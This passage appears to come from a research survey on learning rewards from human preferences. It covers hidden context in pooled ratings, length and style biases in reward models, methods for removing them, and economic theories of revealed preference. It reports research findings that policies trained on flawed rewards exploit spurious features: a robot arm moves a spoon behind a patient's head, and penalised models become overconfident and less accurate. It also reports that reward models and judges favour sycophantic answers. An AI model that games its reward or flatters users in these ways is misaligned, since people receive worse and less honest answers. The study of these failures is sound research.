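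They tested the method on a data set in which some labels recorded which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They did not give the reward model the standard used for each label. They measured hidden context by the share of total score variation that comes from differences between the answers' mean scores. With the bell-curve version, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone, but it fell to 0.53 for the two combined, showing that the method had detected the mix of standards.

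They also measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour.

| Training labels and scoring | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, ten-score distribution, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
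| Both, ten-score distribution, lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The reward model became safer when the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its learned distribution, which penalises answers that score badly on either standard. Learning the distribution did not make the model safer by itself. The researchers also made the hidden context harder to infer by having GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard. In the original data, the prompt usually revealed which standard applied.

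The same cautious rule could help the learners if the short answer is useless to them and the long one is acceptable to everyone, because the short answer would then have the wider spread. It could also let a few people who hate an answer block it even when most people need it. The spread also mixes persistent disagreement with noise. In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk on the work, Hadfield-Menell (2023) called detection the method's main use and advised developers who find high variance to look at their data more carefully.

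Distributional preference learning also loses track of which preferences belong to the same person. Suppose half the users like a tutorial's first lesson and half like its second. The same half may like both, leaving the other half with nothing, or each half may like a different lesson, so that everyone gets something. Each lesson has the same score distribution in both cases. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) make this criticism in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* for tasks with several steps, and say it is not an issue when a chatbot's answer is judged by itself. It still matters for personalisation, because the model can't use a user's reaction to one answer to predict their reaction to the next. In a simulation with four kinds of annotator in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), distributional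 preference learning captured the overall spread of rewards but could not separate the four groups.

The training loss also treats the two answers' scores in a comparison as independent draws. Zhang and colleagues instead allow the scores to be correlated, and base the correlation on how many annotators called the pair a tie. But Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that in a standard model with bell-curve utilities, pairwise choices cannot identify such correlations. Suppose answers A, B and C each win half their comparisons. If people's utilities for the three are unrelated, each will win a third of the time when people choose the best of all three. If each person likes A and B equally, C will win half the time, while A and B share the rest. The pairwise data are the same in both cases, but the best-of-three choices differ. Chidambaram,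 Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, likewise argue for three-way preferences when the groups behind the data are unknown.

### When pooling is reasonable

A pooled reward model is simple to train and needs no record of who chose what. That protects privacy, since a history of someone's choices can reveal their health, income or politics. Modelling each type of user separately requires such records or some substitute for them, as well as more training and storage.

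Pooling also works well when the differences are error. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count ranks options by average utility if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option, under a mild condition on the distribution's shape. Random misjudgements that affect all answers equally are noise of this kind. When the noise is unequal, the ranking may no longer follow average utility. In one of their simulations, each option had an average utility of a, but when a was above 0.8, the option's utility was either 2a or 0 with equal probability. The pooled scores peaked just below a = 0.8, even though options with higher a had higher average utility.

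A developer may want a single standard even when people sincerely disagree. Shirali and colleagues mention truth and safety as cases where one model for everyone may be better than personalisation. A rule that limits the influence of strong feelings also has some appeal, since Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The pooled ranking in the 70–30 example might be right. The calculation assumed that everyone has the same noise scale, which cannot be confirmed from choices alone. If the learners preferred the long answer by only 1 but had a noise scale of ¼ because they read more carefully, they would still choose it 98% of the time. The average gap would then be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in favour of the short answer, and the pooled model would rank the two answers correctly.

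## What happens when length and style are treated as irrelevant?

A reward model trained on pooled choices can learn to use anything that helps predict the average choice, including an answer's length and layout. Many developers regard these influences as bias and try to remove them, because training a language model on the reward model's scores exaggerates whatever raises those scores. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with an ordinary reward model in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, and its answers became about a third longer. But removing the effect of length assumes that length is a nuisance, and the choices alone may not support that assumption.

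### Why developers try to remove nuisance features

A reward model can rely on a nuisance feature without visible harm until training exploits it. Tien, He and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). In their causal diagram, some features affect the true reward, while "nuisance variables" do not affect it but may be correlated with features that do.

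In one task, a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon. The signed distance between spoon and mouth changes sign behind the head, but nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, so signed distance predicted preferences about as well as actual distance. The reward model learned to give higher rewards for lower signed distances, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

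The researchers generated 52,326 preferences for each task from a true reward they had written. The learned rewards predicted new preferences very well but produced poor behaviour.

| Task | Accuracy on new preferences | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
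| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad behaviour higher than the good behaviour, so the fault lay in the reward, not the training. Removing irrelevant features from the reward model's input helped a great deal, and in the reaching task performance rose almost in proportion to the number removed. These results strongly support removing irrelevant features, but Tien and colleagues knew which ones to remove because they had written the true reward, and nobody has a list of the features that are irrelevant to a person's taste in answers.

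### How much reward models overvalue style

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with human judges on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily). For each feature, they took answers to 100 questions and had a language model rewrite each answer to exaggerate that feature, then rewrite the result to undo the exaggeration, so that both versions in a pair carried the marks of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which version was better.

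Skew measures how often a model prefers the exaggerated version, and miscalibration measures how often its choice differs from the human majority's. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five features. For vagueness and jargon it was above 50%, so flipping a coin would have matched the human majority's choice more often. Language models acting as judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

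List formatting shows why both measures are necessary. Models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but lists had the lowest miscalibration of the five features because people usually preferred them too. A strong association between a feature and the reward therefore does not by itself show that the feature is a nuisance.

Across the five features, having more of the feature correlated with winning at an average of +0.36 when a reward model chose and −0.12 when people chose. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify small imbalances in their training data. In a sample of that data, when only one answer contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. For lists the figure was 65.5%, which may reflect what the annotators wanted. The comparison between reward models and people also treats the majority of three judges as correct, so a reward model that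 agrees with a dissenting judge counts as miscalibrated even if that judge's preference is sincere.

To repair the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the rejected answer, and kept the other answer labeled as better. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. Scores on a standard test of overall accuracy hardly changed. But miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

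The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection. The original models preferred lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often. But in the added pairs, the rejected answer always has the feature, so training on them lowers the feature's score whether or not it was too high to begin with.

Similar overcorrection may already affect widely used reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics questions. Each question had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer. Padding raised the average length of the correct answers from 171 words to 477. By the researchers' standard, a reward model could respond to length as long as padding did not change how often the correct answer beat the wrong one.

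The oldest model chose correctly about half the time when the answers were of similar length, but much more often when the correct one was padded, so it was rewarding length. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage wordiness, chose correctly less often when the correct answer was padded.

The five models also penalised doubt, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure". On questions the reward models could otherwise get right, they favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.

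### How the removal methods work

One approach is to balance the data. The developer groups comparisons by the difference in length between the two answers, then discards some until the longer answer wins exactly half the comparisons in each group. If the longer answer won 70 of the 100 comparisons in a group, the developer keeps 30 of those wins and all 30 losses.

Balancing can create a bias against length where none existed. Suppose annotators care only about accuracy, and the longer answer wins 70% of the time because it is usually more accurate. Balancing the data means keeping only three in seven of those wins, which multiplies the longer answer's odds of winning by 3/7, whatever the difference in accuracy. Two equally accurate answers should each win half the time, but in the balanced data the shorter one wins 70% of the time. This may help explain why, when Bu and colleagues trained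 a language model with a reward model fitted to balanced data, its answers became 37% shorter than before training.

A developer can instead leave the data alone and correct the scores. The crudest version subtracts a fixed penalty for each character. A more flexible version, by Huang and colleagues, estimates the typical score at each length and subtracts it. This can also overcorrect. Suppose a reward model's score is 2 × accuracy + 1 × length, where both features are in standard units and have a correlation of 0.5. A regression of the score on length alone has a slope of 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, because the slope includes some of the effect of accuracy. Subtracting 2 × length leaves 2 × accuracy − 1 × length, so the corrected score penalises length. Including accuracy in the regression would avoid this, but would require measuring it.

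Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) compared both corrections with their own method in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. Their method finds individual neurons whose activity rises or falls with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the question, and sets each one to its median value. These neurons make up fewer than 2% of the total. The table shows how often one reward model picked the better answer.

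| Correction | Better answer is more polished | Better answer is plainer | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Fitted length effect subtracted | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neurons fixed at medians | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Subtracting the fitted effect replaced a bias towards polished answers with a smaller bias towards plain ones and left overall accuracy unchanged. Fixing the neurons avoided this trade-off for this reward model, but mainly because it changed very little. Shinoda and colleagues still report that language models trained on the resulting labels were slightly better.

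Other methods separate length from quality inside the reward model. ODIN (2024) gives the reward model two outputs, or "heads". Both learn to predict people's choices, but training also pushes one to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length head and uses the other as the reward.

A score can be uncorrelated with length and still depend on it. Suppose short, medium and long answers are equally common and score 0, 1 and 0. The correlation is zero, but length determines the score. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, therefore penalise mutual information, which is zero only when two quantities are independent and is 0.92 bits in this example. Their method trains the scores to contain as much information as possible about people's choices and as little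 as possible about length, format or sycophancy. They report better results on a range of benchmarks. But if people really prefer medium-length answers, this stricter penalty will remove a preference that a correlation penalty would keep.

Developers can also edit a finished reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score. Fein and colleagues average the final activations for padded answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the difference to a vector p of length 1. For each new answer with activations h, they remove the part that lies along p:

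h′ = h − (p·h)p.

The score is a weighted sum of these activations, so removing p from the weights would have the same effect. On a separate benchmark, this edit cut the oldest model's correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07, while average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the researchers used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to mathematics questions, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

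The same technique failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. The reward models seem to represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way, so there was no separate "sycophancy" direction to remove.

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit reward models' weights and choose which features to correct for each new data set. They rank features by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each correction would change the scores. Across five reward models, average accuracy on pairs where the worse answer was more polished rose from 52.5% to 60.8%.

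The ranking does not use the new data set's record of which answers people preferred. If the scores depend strongly on length because those people want long answers, length will still rank highly for correction. The method limits how much each edit may reduce accuracy on the original data, but that gives little protection to a new group of people with different tastes.

### When length matters

Bu and colleagues argue that earlier corrections reduce accuracy because they treat length in the same way for every request. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may want more detail than someone who asks what makes garlic spicy. Their adaptive method has a quality head and a length head, but keeps both, and adds a third component that reads the request x and decides how much length should count:

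r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + w(x) × length score(x, y).

They compared it with an ordinary reward model, data balancing and ODIN on a set of questions with human preferences.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Errors when people chose the longer answer | Errors when people chose the shorter answer | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 0.51 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | −0.11 |
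| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | −0.07 |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | −0.02 |

Balancing and ODIN made many fewer errors when people chose the shorter answer, but many more when people chose the longer one. The adaptive method changed errors less in both cases and had the best overall accuracy. Its scores were also the least correlated with length, even though it is the only one of the three that deliberately keeps a length term. A near-zero correlation therefore does not show that length has stopped affecting the scores.

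The improvement carried over to language model training. According to GPT-4o, a model trained with the adaptive method beat one trained with the ordinary reward model in 37% of comparisons and lost in 28%, with the rest tied. Against the same opponent, a model trained with ODIN won 28% and lost 31%, and one trained with balanced data won 25% and lost 45%. The adaptive method's advantage in accuracy over the ordinary reward model did not hold with two other base models, where it was slightly less accurate, though still more accurate than the other corrections.

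Bu and colleagues call a comparison "length-sensitive" if people chose the longer answer and "length-neutral" if they chose the shorter one. These labels don't depend on the reason for the choice. The accountant's comparison would count as length-sensitive even though he chose the long answer because it was correct, while a comparison in which someone chose a short answer because they wanted brevity would count as length-neutral. The error rates measure how well each method predicts both kinds of choice, but not whether it has learned when length matters.

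The weight w(x) also depends only on the request. If the accountant and the learner type the same question about a loan, length will count equally for both. The method can learn that explanations for beginners should be longer, but it can't tell that a user is a beginner unless the request reveals it.

### When the bias moves to another feature

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection. Features such as length, confidence and sycophancy are correlated, so when a developer stops rewarding one, training may exploit another instead.

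Lamparth and colleagues call a feature "spurious" if the average true reward does not depend on it once the request and the other measured features are fixed. For example, if longer answers are better only because they are more accurate, length is spurious as long as accuracy is among the measured features. If nobody measures accuracy, length will look relevant. They acknowledge that length will usually count as relevant under their definition, because it often carries some useful information of its own.

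To test for substitution, they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with a strong reward model and a length penalty:

corrected reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

A token is a word or part of a word. They tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs each.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
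| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (chance = 0.5) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate on trivia questions. Training without the penalty left both at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, and sycophancy did not change significantly.

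One likely reason is that expressions of doubt make a response longer. At the strongest setting, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8 points, in addition to whatever the reward model already deducts for sounding unsure. That could explain the rise in confidence, but it is less clear that it explains the much larger fall in accuracy. The penalty may also have discouraged text that helped the model reach the right answer. The experiment used one small language model and one reward model, so it shows that this kind of failure can happen but not how common it is.

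### Why a benchmark can miss the problem

Developers usually test a correction by having the reward model score a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a reward model's score is accuracy + length + confidence, while the true reward is accuracy alone. The three features are unrelated in the test set, and the correction removes length exactly, leaving accuracy + confidence. Before training, the features of the language model's answers follow a joint normal distribution, and the weight τ on the KL penalty is 1.

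In this setting, rewarding length raises the average of every other feature by that feature's covariance with length in the language model's original answers. Removing length from the reward reverses the effect:

change in accuracy = −Cov(accuracy, length)

change in confidence = −Cov(confidence, length).

The result therefore depends on which language model the developer trains.

| Cov(accuracy, length) | Cov(confidence, length) | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Result |
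|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Success with a side effect |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |
| +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | Bias substitution |

The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in all four rows, so the test scores are too. The proof assumes that the test answers don't come from the language model being trained, which is normal for reward-model benchmarks. A developer who samples answers from that language model can measure the covariances, although these may change as training changes the model.

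Pooling different requests in one statistic can also hide a bias. Suppose one request gets a 100-word answer that scores 2 and a 200-word answer that scores 1, while another gets a 300-word answer that scores 2.5 and a 400-word answer that scores 1.5. The correlation between length and score across the four answers is zero, even though the shorter answer to each request scores one point higher.

Lamparth and colleagues found this pattern when they tested Huang and colleagues' correction on five reward models. On one set of prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and for three of them the correlation was larger in size than before the correction. A language model learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, so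 the pooled figure was misleading.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward models and similar training methods. In five of them, true reward fell in at least one setting, including two failures found in Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Another 12 reported an improvement after optimisation but did not report enough about other features to rule out that one bias had replaced another. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on true reward after optimisation. None of the 30 reported enough to establish that a bias had been removed without another taking its place, though this is not evidence that most of the corrections failed.

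### What a correction can justify

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing how a correction changes the language model's answers. The developer uses each reward model, original and corrected, to train the same language model briefly or to pick the best of many answers it has written. The developer then compares the two sets of answers on quality and at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The researchers also recommend repeating the test with a language model from a different family and reporting how much the correction changes the spread of the scores, because a change of scale affects training even if every ranking stays the same.

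If quality falls, the developer can try a weaker correction, such as removing half the length effect. If that improves quality and removing all of it does not, the original correction was too strong. If no amount of correction helps, length probably carried useful information.

Liu and colleagues ran part of this test by training two language models, each once with the original reward model and once with an edited version. Another language model judged the results. With the edited reward, one model's average answer was 285 words instead of 331, its quality rating rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10, and it was verbose and sycophantic less often. The other model also became less wordy and less sycophantic, with almost no change in quality. These results are good evidence that a correction can help in training. However, the main results do not cover the trained models' confidence or factual accuracy,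 the areas where the length penalty did harm.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that their test can distinguish the four results in the table above, but the proof assumes that the tester can measure the true reward and has a complete list of spurious features. In practice, a developer can show only that a correction improved a chosen measure of quality without changing the other features on a chosen list. Training could still exploit a feature missing from the list.

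Whether length is spurious also depends on whose reward is treated as the true one. Length is spurious for the accountant but relevant for the learner. It is also relevant to the average of their rewards, so a developer who uses that average as the standard has a reason to keep length in the score even when the user is the accountant. Lamparth and colleagues note that correcting for a feature amounts to declaring it spurious, whether or not preference data could establish that it is.

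## Who decides which influences on a choice are irrelevant?

Like developers who correct for length, economists who judge policies by people's choices have to treat some influences as irrelevant. Workplace pensions usually have more members when employers enrol staff automatically and let them opt out than when staff have to opt in. If the default has nothing to do with whether a pension is good for someone, some of these choices are a poor guide to what employees want, and the economist has to decide which ones.

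### Options and conditions

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, and d is the ancillary condition, a feature of the situation that may change what a person chooses but that the analyst ignores when judging what is good for them. Examples of ancillary conditions include the time of the choice, which option is the default, and an arbitrary number shown to the person beforehand. Option x is "unambiguously chosen" over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available.

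Suppose a user compares a long answer and a short one twice, with their positions swapped the second time. If the user chooses the long answer both times, and would under every other condition, the long answer is unambiguously chosen. If the user picks whichever answer is on the left, the rule ranks neither above the other.

The rule never produces a cycle. If it ranked A above B, B above C and C above A, a person offered all three could not choose any of them, because each would rank below another available option. But people do choose something from such a set, so the cycle is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that every other rule that never overrules a person's choices ranks fewer pairs.

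Even so, it leaves many pairs unranked. In one of their examples, a shopper takes strawberry jam when there is one other flavour but takes nothing when there are thirty. The rule does not determine whether jam or nothing is better for this shopper. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, accepts the same kind of gap in money values. If someone would sell an object for anything between $3 and $5, depending on the presentation, the analyst concludes only that it is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

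The word "never" makes the rule too strict for preference data. In the Bradley–Terry model, every answer has some chance of winning, so with enough comparisons no answer would be unambiguously chosen over any other. A developer could relax the rule and rank A above B if the user chooses A more than half the time under each condition. A would then rank above B for a user who chooses A 70% of the time when it is on the left and 60% when it is on the right. If the second figure were 45%, the rule would not rank either answer above the other.

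Bernheim and Rangel reject counting choices across all conditions and following the majority. The count is arbitrary because an analyst can subdivide a condition into as many variants as they like, and people may choose best in a rare condition.

### The delegation test

All of this depends on separating the options from the conditions. If every detail of a situation went into the description of an option, an option such as "the long answer, on the left, on Tuesday morning" would be available only once, and we could learn nothing from the choice about any other situation. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision. A red car is still red if another person picks it for you, so its colour belongs to the option. A condition that concerns the act of choosing does change, because the chooser is different.

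The table applies this test to an assistant that picks an answer on the user's behalf.

| Influence | What happens when the assistant picks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The user still has to read a long answer | Part of the option |
| Position on the screen | The user sees one answer, so there is no left or right | Ancillary condition |
| Time of choosing | The user no longer chooses at any time | Ancillary condition |
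| Time of reading | The user still reads the answer at that time | Part of the option |

Length is clearly a property of the option, so a developer cannot justify removing its effect by calling it a condition of choice. But the test does not show that length matters to anyone. Length is a property of the answer for both the accountant and the learner. To discount length in the accountant's choices, a developer needs a different argument, such as evidence that the accountant mistook padding for thoroughness.

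Position is the easiest influence to call irrelevant, at least when two answers are shown side by side. The order of material within an answer is different, because an answer that begins with its conclusion does so no matter who selects it.

The timing of a choice is harder to classify. Bernheim and Rangel count hunger as part of the circumstances in which someone consumes an option, not as an ancillary condition. By the same reasoning, the nurse's tiredness should count if the nurse will read the answer while tired, but not if the nurse is choosing at the end of a shift for somebody who is rested. In an ordinary chat, the user chooses and reads at almost the same moment, so we cannot use the data to separate the effect of tiredness on choosing from its effect on reading.

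People may also disagree with their earlier selves. Suppose a student asks a tutoring assistant on Sunday to give only hints on Wednesday, then on Wednesday asks for the full solution. The Sunday request may be wiser because the student was not yet tempted, or the Wednesday one because the student now knows how hard the problem is. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices alone cannot resolve a conflict of this form. They treat the time of choice as an ancillary condition and leave the two options unranked.

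They also acknowledge that analysts may draw the line between options and conditions differently, whichever test they use. Their framework works with any line, and when two analysts reach different conclusions, it shows whether that is because they drew the line differently.

### When each person makes only one choice

Applying the unambiguous choice rule requires knowing what the same person would choose under several conditions, but most data sets record one choice per person. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows what an analyst can still learn from such data. The paper uses "frame" for a condition, such as the default, that affects choices but not preferences.

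Suppose an employer assigns staff to two enrolment policies at random. When enrolment is the default, 80% of staff end up in the pension, and when it is not, 40% do. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

- The default does not change which option an employee prefers.
- The assignment to defaults is unrelated to how employees would choose.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option.
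- The default only ever pulls people towards itself.

The 40% who enrol when they have to opt in would also stay enrolled if enrolment were the default. The 20% who opt out when enrolment is the default would also stay out if they had to opt in. So 60% of employees choose consistently, and two thirds of those (40/60) prefer to enrol. The other 40% follow the default, so their choices don't show what they prefer. The share of all employees who prefer to enrol is therefore between 40%, if none of the default-followers do, and 80%, if all of them do.

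The assumption that a default only attracts people matters a great deal. Suppose instead that 20% of employees are contrarians who enrol only when enrolment is not the default, 60% follow the default, and 20% always enrol. The enrolment rates are again 80% and 40%. But now only 20% of employees choose consistently, and the share who prefer enrolment could be anything from 20% to 100%.

The same arithmetic works for the position of an answer. If users choose A 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, then 50% choose A regardless of position, 30% choose B regardless, and 20% choose whichever answer comes first, so between 50% and 70% of users prefer A. This calculation assumes that each user would always make the same choice when shown the answers in the same order. If everybody flipped a coin, A would win half the time in both positions, and the formula would count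 every user as consistent. A developer with noisy data would have to account for the noise before using the formula.

### Why consistent choosers may differ from the rest

It is tempting to assume that the people who follow the default have the same preferences as everyone else, which would put the share who prefer enrolment at two thirds. The exact relationship is

share of everyone who prefers it = share of consistent choosers who prefer it − Cov(prefers it, consistent) / share who are consistent.

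The covariance is zero only if consistency is unrelated to preference. Goldin and Reck give two reasons why the two may be related. A factor such as education could affect both. Alternatively, people may override a default only when a lot is at stake. If employees who want the pension would gain a lot from it and those who don't would lose only a little, the first group will opt in, but many of the second will not bother to opt out. In the extreme case where everyone who follows the default would slightly prefer not to enrol, the covariance is 0.16, and the true share is 0.67 − 0.16/0.60 = 0.40.

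An analyst who knows more about the employees can make a better estimate. Suppose half of them are new and half are long-serving.

| Group | Enrol by default | Enrol by opting in | Consistent | Consistent choosers who prefer enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 80% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Long-serving | 80% | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| Everyone | 80% | 40% | 60% | 67% |

Long-serving employees are over-represented among the consistent choosers. Weighting each group by its actual share of employees lowers the estimate from 67% to 62.5%. This still assumes that, within each group, people who follow the default want the same things as people who do not.

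Researchers can also change how easily the frame sways people without changing what they want, for example by having some of them memorise a ten-digit number before they choose. The additional people swayed reveal something about the preferences of those near the margin. In real pension data, Goldin and Reck found that a sizeable majority of consistent employees preferred to enrol, but that sensitivity to the default was strongly related to preference, so it would have been wrong to treat consistent employees as typical.

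People can also choose consistently and still be biased, if the bias operates under every frame. Goldin and Reck give the example of people who undervalue the future whichever option is the default. Similarly, an annotator who falls for flattery may choose the flattering answer in either position. Swapping the positions would remove the effect of order but not the effect of flattery, so the analyst would record the effect of flattery as a preference.

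### Can behaviour separate values from irrationality?

These methods all assume something about when choices reflect preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe a person by a reward R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour π = p(R).

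For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward. The simplest example is a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward is. The table gives four explanations for why a user always chooses the longer answer.

| What the user values | How the user chooses |
|---|---|
| Long answers | Picks what they value more |
| Short answers | Picks what they value less |
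| Nothing | Picks long answers out of fixed habit |
| Doing exactly what they do | Always succeeds |

More observations of the same user will never distinguish these explanations, because they make the same predictions about everything the user does. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that in physics, two theories with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice. These explanations are not interchangeable for an assistant, because it would give long answers under the one in the top row and short answers under the one in the next row.

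The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and show that this does not help. Take any explanation (p, R), and define the opposite planner −p as the one that does with a reward what p would do with its negative. Applying −p to −R gives

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

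An explanation in which people want the opposite of what they seem to want predicts the same behaviour as the sensible explanation. It is also about as simple, because two sign changes make the program only slightly longer.

The explanations in the last two rows of the table may even be simpler than a realistic one. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and those two contain almost nothing else. A realistic explanation must also specify how strong each bias is, when it operates and in whom. This part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is qualitative, and they present it as a conjecture. How simple an explanation is also depends on the programming language it is written in, though they argue that any reasonable language would give the same result.

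A small version of this problem arises in reward models. In the formula σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), reversing the sign of both β and every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged. Developers rule out the reversed version by requiring β to be positive, which amounts to assuming that people tend to choose what they value. Few would object to that assumption, but it does not come from the data.

Systematic bias is harder to deal with than random noise. Suppose a person rates an answer on a 100-point scale after seeing an irrelevant number s on the screen, and the ratings average 45 + s/4. If s does not vary, an analyst can treat the remaining scatter as noise and average it out. If s varies, a model with a fixed value and random noise no longer fits, but two other models fit equally well. In one, the answer is worth 60 to the person, and their rating shifts a quarter of the way from 60 towards s.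 In the other, the answer is worth 45 + s/4 to them, and they report this without bias. Both models need the same formula, so neither is simpler.

When a random number influences someone's answer, we usually attribute the influence to bias, but only because we already believe that a random number cannot make an answer better. Armstrong and Mindermann call beliefs like this, about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or which rewards are likely, "normative assumptions". They infer that people share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about who is being irrational.

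Such weak assumptions are enough to rule out the strangest explanations. If people usually choose what they value when they understand the options, the learner does not secretly hate long answers. But that assumption does not settle whether a particular user likes length for itself or takes it as a sign of quality, since either kind of user could be choosing what seems best to them. The proof is therefore most useful for finding where an assumption has entered. In the pension example, the assumptions were that consistent choosers prefer what they choose and that the default does not matter to them.

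In *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (2022), Armstrong summarises work with Rebecca Gorman on two dangers. A system can mistake a bias for a value and reinforce it, and a system that knows people's biases can exploit them without giving anything of value in return. Armstrong and Gorman therefore recommend teaching the system preferences that people have labelled as preferences.

### Is there a true preference underneath?

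Many behavioural economists assume that people would have consistent preferences if they reasoned without error, and try to reconstruct those preferences from people's choices. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They see no psychological evidence for such an agent.

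In one experiment, students valued a coffee mug. The median valuation was $3.12 among those choosing between a mug and money, and $7.12 among those who had been given a mug and could sell it back. Both groups could leave with the same things, so the difference seems irrational. But the experiment does not show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high. In another experiment, workers picked a snack for the following week and were more likely to pick an unhealthy one in the late afternoon, when they were hungrier. The time of choosing is a poor reason to pick a Mars bar over an apple for next week, but the apple is not necessarily the correct choice.

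Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are easy to identify. If two energy suppliers sell the same product, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has almost certainly made a mistake, because price gives an objective ranking. The equivalent for an assistant would be an answer with the wrong monthly loan payment, but there is no objective ranking for how warm or detailed an answer should be.

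In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) agrees with much of this criticism and develops it into a dilemma. If the hidden preferences are real mental states, every inconsistent choice goes against the person's own judgement at the time, which is implausible. If they are only what the person would prefer under ideal conditions, they may not be the person's own. Someone who knew everything might not want to read, but that doesn't show that reading is worthless to the person as they are now.

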